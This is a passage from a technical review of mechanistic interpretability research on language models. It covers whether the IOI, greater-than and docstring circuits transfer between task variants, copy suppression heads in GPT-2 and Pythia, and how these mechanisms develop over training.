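A circuit that is stable on one kind of prompt can still fail on another kind that expresses the same task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this on IOI, addition, sequence completion and entity binding (recalling, for example, which object is in box D), but not on greater-than or docstring completion.

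For each task, they wrote variants that differed in complexity, syntax or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts from another variant. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit did worse than the second variant's own circuit by more than random variation could explain.

| Model | Transfer in both directions | In one direction only | In neither direction |
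|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26 | 37 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14 | 43 | 3 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In GPT-2 small, all three pairs that transferred in both directions came from sequence completion. None of the seven IOI pairs did.

Transfer in only one direction may mean that one variant needs everything the other needs, plus something more. The greater-than results are similar. On rising lists of years, the model used the whole original circuit and three more components. Hanna and colleagues did not test whether a circuit found on lists would work equally well on prompts about wars.

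Rai and colleagues also show that one faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms. In Llama, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 for faithfulness on entity binding, and a circuit for entity binding scored only 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Only 2% of its connections were in neither of the separate circuits.

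A circuit found on ordinary docstrings could likewise combine matching and line counting, and measuring its faithfulness would not reveal this. Heimersheim and Janiak reduced this risk by using longer function definitions.

Wu and colleagues found that different sentence templates use different circuits, and they doubt that any circuit can cover a whole task. But they list only one greater-than template, so their evidence comes mainly from their other tasks, IOI and subject-verb agreement.

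### Which claims have held up

The best-supported claim about the greater-than circuit is that the late MLPs produce the preference for later years, with MLP 10 contributing most directly. The published circuit also matters far more than a random one of the same size. Two other claims are now weaker, because about half of the listed connections are unnecessary and automated searches often do not select the same heads. The heads may still carry the start year, since their influence could be divided among many connections that each fall below a search's cutoff. None of these tests covered how the heads find the year, whether the MLPs use numerical order, or whether the circuit gives the same answer as the model on prompts where the model is wrong.

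Later tests strengthen the evidence that eight heads can produce most of the model's correct answers in docstring completion, because they still do so when constants replace the other heads. The tests also weaken the claim that the circuit works at the stated token positions, and the circuit does not explain most of the model's errors. The tests provide little evidence about L0H2 and L0H4, the heads that respond only to the docstring's structure. Line counting remains unexplained, and the artificial prompts do not show how much the circuit contributes in real code.

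## The same mechanisms in other models and during training

All three 2023 analyses describe fully trained models, and two of them describe GPT-2 small. Researchers have since looked for the same mechanisms in other models and at earlier stages of training. They often found similar heads but seldom the complete mechanism. Some components that help with a task at the end of training harm performance at the beginning.

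### Copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium and Pythia

McDougall and colleagues repeated their QK test on all 384 heads of GPT-2 Medium (24 layers of 16) to find heads that attend most to the predicted word. The two heads with the strongest results were among the three that most reduce the model's prediction of the correct name in IOI sentences. The chance of two randomly chosen heads both being in that group is about 1 in 25,000. However, the test measures only where the heads attend. The researchers did not report how the heads' outputs affect predictions across the vocabulary, or how much of the heads' effect on web text comes from copy suppression.

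The original evidence for copy suppression in Pythia comes only from the heads' scores on IOI sentences and repeated sequences, and the effect is weaker. The Pythia models were trained without dropout and use separate matrices for embedding and unembedding, so copy suppression requires neither dropout nor a shared matrix. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge they have no mechanistic understanding of copy suppression outside GPT-2 small.

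### Docstrings and other code

The three-layer attention-only model that fails at docstrings may have had too little data or capacity, as Nanda suggested. Its residual stream has only 512 dimensions. Three-layer models that differ only in having MLPs succeed, which fits this explanation but does not confirm it, because MLPs add a new kind of computation as well as more parameters. An MLP could modify the token embeddings, as L0H5 does in the four-layer model and MLP 0 does in GPT-2 small. Nobody has reported tracing the circuit in the models with MLPs, so they may also rely more on another method, such as line counting.

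*Solution or Skeleton?* (2026) studies a simpler kind of copying in three newer code models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. The models either write a function's first line of code or copy a placeholder, "# Your code here", from a neighbouring function. In each model, the researchers disabled the 16 heads that attended most to the neighbouring function. This removed 28% to 58% of the copying effect, while disabling random heads from the same layers removed at most 4%.

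Only one or two of the 12 heads with the largest individual effects in each model passed a prefix-matching test for induction heads. Induction heads accounted for 7% to 13% of the total positive effect of single heads. In the docstring model, by contrast, the argument movers depend on a search term supplied by L1H4, which acts as an induction head. The results show that copying in code need not depend on induction heads, but the two tasks are too different to show that larger models complete docstrings in another way.

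### Stable algorithms and changing heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed circuits for IOI, greater-than and two other tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance. They then scored the circuit's heads on standard tests for induction, succession, name moving and copy suppression.

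In most of the models, induction heads appeared after about 2 billion tokens of training, and the models learned greater-than immediately afterward. Successor heads appeared at around the same time. Models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task at about the same rate. The timing of the induction and successor heads fits both the idea that heads find the start year by induction and the evidence that L9H1 of GPT-2 small is a successor head. However, the researchers scored only attention heads, so they did not test whether Pythia's MLPs make the comparison in the same way.

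Individual heads changed roles even while performance stayed steady. In the 160-million-parameter model, L5H9 was the main successor head for most of training but stopped acting as one near the end, just as L11H0 became a stronger successor head. L4H6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion.

To test whether the algorithm also changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step in the IOI circuit came from the expected kind of head:

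share = effect of ablating the expected heads / effect of ablating all heads that could influence that step

For the last step, name movers and copy suppression heads together had a share above 70%, and the shares for the other steps were generally above 50%. These figures changed little once the circuit had formed and were similar across model sizes, although the circuit in the 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate token heads. The evidence for a stable algorithm comes from IOI, because the researchers did not test the steps in this way for greater-than. For that task, they report when the heads appeared and how large the circuits were. Larger models used more components for greater-than, with a correlation of 0.9 between model size and circuit size.

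All these models belong to one family and learned from the same data. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* compares models from different families on greater-than. It reports the effect of ablating the five heads whose attention best fitted the task:

| Model | Change in accuracy on greater-than |
|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | −69 percentage points |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | −5 percentage points |
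| OLMo 1B | −1 percentage point |

Ablating random heads from the same layers had no effect on average. In OLMoE, removing the previous token heads did the most damage. The models may use different algorithms, but backup heads taking over in OLMo and OLMoE could also explain a small effect. The paper's methods also warrant some caution, because it reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name in only 57% of IOI sentences, whereas Wang and colleagues found 99.3%.

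### Copying develops before suppression

Dahiya and Blondin investigated why early Pythia models prefer the repeated name in IOI sentences. They call the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy the floor. In the models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, the floor comes after 1,000 or 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when accuracy in choosing between the two names is only 29% to 36%. The models are not getting worse at language in general, since the loss on ordinary text falls steadily throughout this period in the smallest of the three. Accuracy also fell below 50% in all nine additional training runs that the researchers checked.

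The dip concerns only the choice between the two names. At the lowest point of the dip, the 160-million-parameter model gives the repeated name a probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%, and on almost 99% of prompts its most likely next token is neither name.

To find what causes the wrong preference, Dahiya and Blondin looked for heads whose ablation improved the model's answers on a separate set of prompts, and found 21 in the 160-million-parameter model. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages from sentences with no repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.80 in that model, 0.29 in the 410-million-parameter model and 0.38 in the largest.

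In another experiment, Dahiya and Blondin showed that these heads copy names. They left the prompt unchanged but replaced the values the heads read at the repeated name's first mention with values for a different name. In the 160-million-parameter model, the repeated name's logit fell by 2.0 and the substituted name's rose by 2.3.

They chose the later suppressing heads at the end of training by replacing each head's output with its average, one head at a time, and selecting the head whose replacement lowered the logit difference most. A head that promotes the right name could also meet this criterion, so the evidence for suppression comes from where the selected heads attend and what they write. The output columns below show how strongly each head writes in the direction of the repeated name. Negative values lower that name's logit.

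| Pythia model | Head | Attention to the second mention: floor | Attention: end | Output: floor | Output: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | L8H9 | 0.009 | 0.934 | −0.03 | −6.22 |
| 410M | L12H12 | 0.062 | 0.336 | −0.005 | −2.10 |
| 1B | L11H0 | 0.014 | 0.527 | −0.03 | −7.27 |

In the 160-million-parameter model, the head's attention develops before most of its output. One thousand steps after the floor, its attention is close to its final value, but its output is only 22% of its final strength. The 410-million-parameter model shows a similar delay.

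These heads are important but not essential. Replacing them at the end of training lowered the logit difference by 1.6 to 2.7, but the models still preferred the right name in 78% to 99% of sentences.

### Moving a trained head into the early model

Dahiya and Blondin also tested whether what the suppressing head learns is enough to correct the early model. They copied the head's query, key, value and output weights from the end of training into the same head at the floor, leaving the rest of the early model as it was. The share of the gap that this closes is

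(logit difference after transplant − floor) / (end of training − floor)

| Pythia model | Floor | After transplant | End of training | Share of gap closed | Accuracy after transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.753 | 0.849 | 3.790 | 35% | 69% |
| 410M | −0.702 | 1.876 | 3.093 | 68% | 89% |
| 1B | −0.543 | 0.984 | 3.226 | 41% | 81% |

The transplanted head computed its output from the early model's own residual stream, so the early model must already contain enough information for the head to find the repeated name and lower its logit. The early head mainly lacked the right weights. In the 160-million-parameter model, multiplying the early head's original output by 16 raised the logit difference only to −0.535, so that output was not just a weaker version of the transplanted head's.

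Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads together closed at most 11% of the gap, so weights from the end of training do not help automatically. The random choice excluded the 20 heads that most strongly promote the right name, so this result does not show that suppression matters more than promotion. In the 410-million-parameter model, transplanting eight of the strongest promoters along with the suppressing head raised the share of the gap closed from 68% to 88%.

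Two GPT-2 models that Stanford researchers trained independently show a similar order of development. At step 1,500, replacing the head that later mattered most had almost no effect. By the end of training, replacing it lowered the logit difference by 1.9 in one model and 1.5 in the other. One of these heads has the same label, L10H7, as the head that McDougall and colleagues studied, but it belongs to a different trained model. Dahiya and Blondin chose both heads by the effect of replacing them and do not report their attention or direct output, so the heads might promote the right name instead of suppressing the wrong one.

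It is unclear why copying comes first, but a small experiment produced a similar dip. Dahiya and Blondin trained two-layer transformers on sequences of three symbols. The answer was normally the last symbol, but if the last symbol repeated the first, the answer was the middle one. When 90% to 98% of the examples followed the ordinary rule, accuracy on the exceptions fell below chance in all ten runs. A common copying rule with a rare exception can therefore produce such a dip, but the experiment does not show that the same imbalance causes it in Pythia.

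### How far does "suppression" name one mechanism?

The suppressing heads that Dahiya and Blondin studied in Pythia help with indirect object identification (IOI) because they lower the logit of the wrong name. In GPT-2 small, L10H7 hurts performance on the same task by lowering the logit of the right name.

Tigges and colleagues found that copy suppression heads in Pythia help by lowering the wrong name's score. They report that both names are already strongly predicted when these heads act, and that the heads lower the one that occurs more often. The same rule could explain the heads in both Pythia and GPT-2 small if they lower whichever name earlier layers predict. In GPT-2 small, that name is usually the right one.

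The evidence for this shared rule is incomplete. Tigges and colleagues classified a head as copy-suppressing if CSPA explained more than 10% of its effect, although the OV and QK parts of CSPA each recover over 50% for many late heads in GPT-2 small. When they studied the algorithm over training, they also kept only heads whose ablation lowered the logit difference, which excludes any head that suppresses the right name. Gupta and colleagues found such heads in Pythia while studying self-repair, and showed that they react when the copying heads' output is missing from their input.

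When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the first MLP's output with its output from a sentence without a repeated name, L8H9's attention to the second mention fell from 0.93 to 0.68. This could happen whether the head responds to earlier predictions or detects repetition. They did not test whether earlier predictions control the attention of the heads they studied.

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) uses the term "copy suppression" for behaviour further from the original mechanism. In its small models, a copying head and a copy-suppressing head attend to the same tokens. They work in parallel, so the suppressing head cannot respond to the copying head's prediction. Instead, it seems to slightly correct the copying head's output. During training, one head first handled a shrinking part of the vocabulary and then switched to copy suppression.

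*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examines how models answer questions with several right answers, listing them one after another. Attention to the answers already given lowers their logits, which helps the model avoid repeating them. Most heads promote some tokens and suppress others, so suppression is not confined to a few negative heads.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) finds suppression in the open-weight model Gemma 3-12B-IT. Adding a negation to a prompt makes its original answer wrong. When the researchers replaced the outputs of five heads with those from the prompt without the negation, the model's preference moved 21.4% towards the original answer on a normalised scale, compared with an average of 2.1% for random sets of heads. A similar experiment on the 4-billion-parameter version gave 29.5%, compared with 12.0%.

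| Heads | What appears to trigger the suppression | What the heads lower |
|---|---|---|
| L10H7 in GPT-2 small | A prediction of a word already in the text | That word |
| Pythia heads studied by Dahiya and Blondin | A repeated name, though the exact signal is unknown | The repeated name |
| List-sorting models | Tokens in the list, without access to the copying head's output | Tokens that the copying head promotes |
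| Heads answering questions with several answers | Answers already given | Those answers |
| Gemma 3 heads | A negation in the prompt | The answer that would be right without it |

"Suppression" therefore describes an effect that several mechanisms can produce. Copy suppression in the original sense also requires that a prediction from earlier layers direct the head's attention. Evidence for this is strongest in GPT-2 small, partial in GPT-2 Medium and the Pythia heads that Gupta and colleagues studied, and missing for the other heads in the table.

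### Greater-than early in training

Dahiya and Blondin found a similar reversal in the greater-than task. At the position of the start year's last two digits, they replaced the residual stream in several early layers with the stream from a prompt with a different year. Early in training this improved the model's answers, but at the end it made them much worse:

| Pythia model | Prompts with a positive probability difference at step 1,000 | Change in probability difference at step 1,000 | Change at the end of training |
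|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 32% | +8 points | −74 points |
| 410M | 55% | +10 points | −67 points |
| 1B | 27% | +32 points | −73 points |

The late result is expected, because the trained model compares the possible end years with the wrong start year. The early result might come from copying. A model that repeats the start year is always wrong, but one that repeats a different year is sometimes right. Step 1,000 is about 2.1 billion tokens into training, close to when Tigges and colleagues saw induction heads appear. If the heads that raise the start year's logit develop before the MLPs learn the comparison, the start year would hurt performance at first. Dahiya and Blondin tested for copying only on IOI, so this explanation is untested.

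Subject-verb agreement shows no such reversal. A similar replacement at a distracting noun improved the score by about 0.02 both early and late. A reversal can also occur without accuracy falling below chance, as in the 410-million-parameter model, which already did slightly better than chance on greater-than at step 1,000.

### Larger and newer models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have traced any of the three circuits in a current large model. Recent work still uses the original models. For example, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* uses the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small as a reference answer. Méloux and colleagues searched for greater-than circuits in Llama-3.2-1B, but their lists of connections do not explain how that model makes the comparison.

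The closest match to greater-than is the number comparison that Hindupur and colleagues traced in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. There too, a head copies a number and MLP neurons make the comparison. The copying head, L14H14, attends to the first number whatever its value, whereas the attention of L7H10 in GPT-2 small varies with the start year. The tasks differ, so the result does not show how Qwen would complete a sentence about the length of a war.

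Researchers could look for copy suppression in any model with open weights by repeating the QK and OV tests. In the many newer models that use rotary position encoding, however, a single QK table would not describe a head, so the QK test would have to cover a range of distances between tokens.
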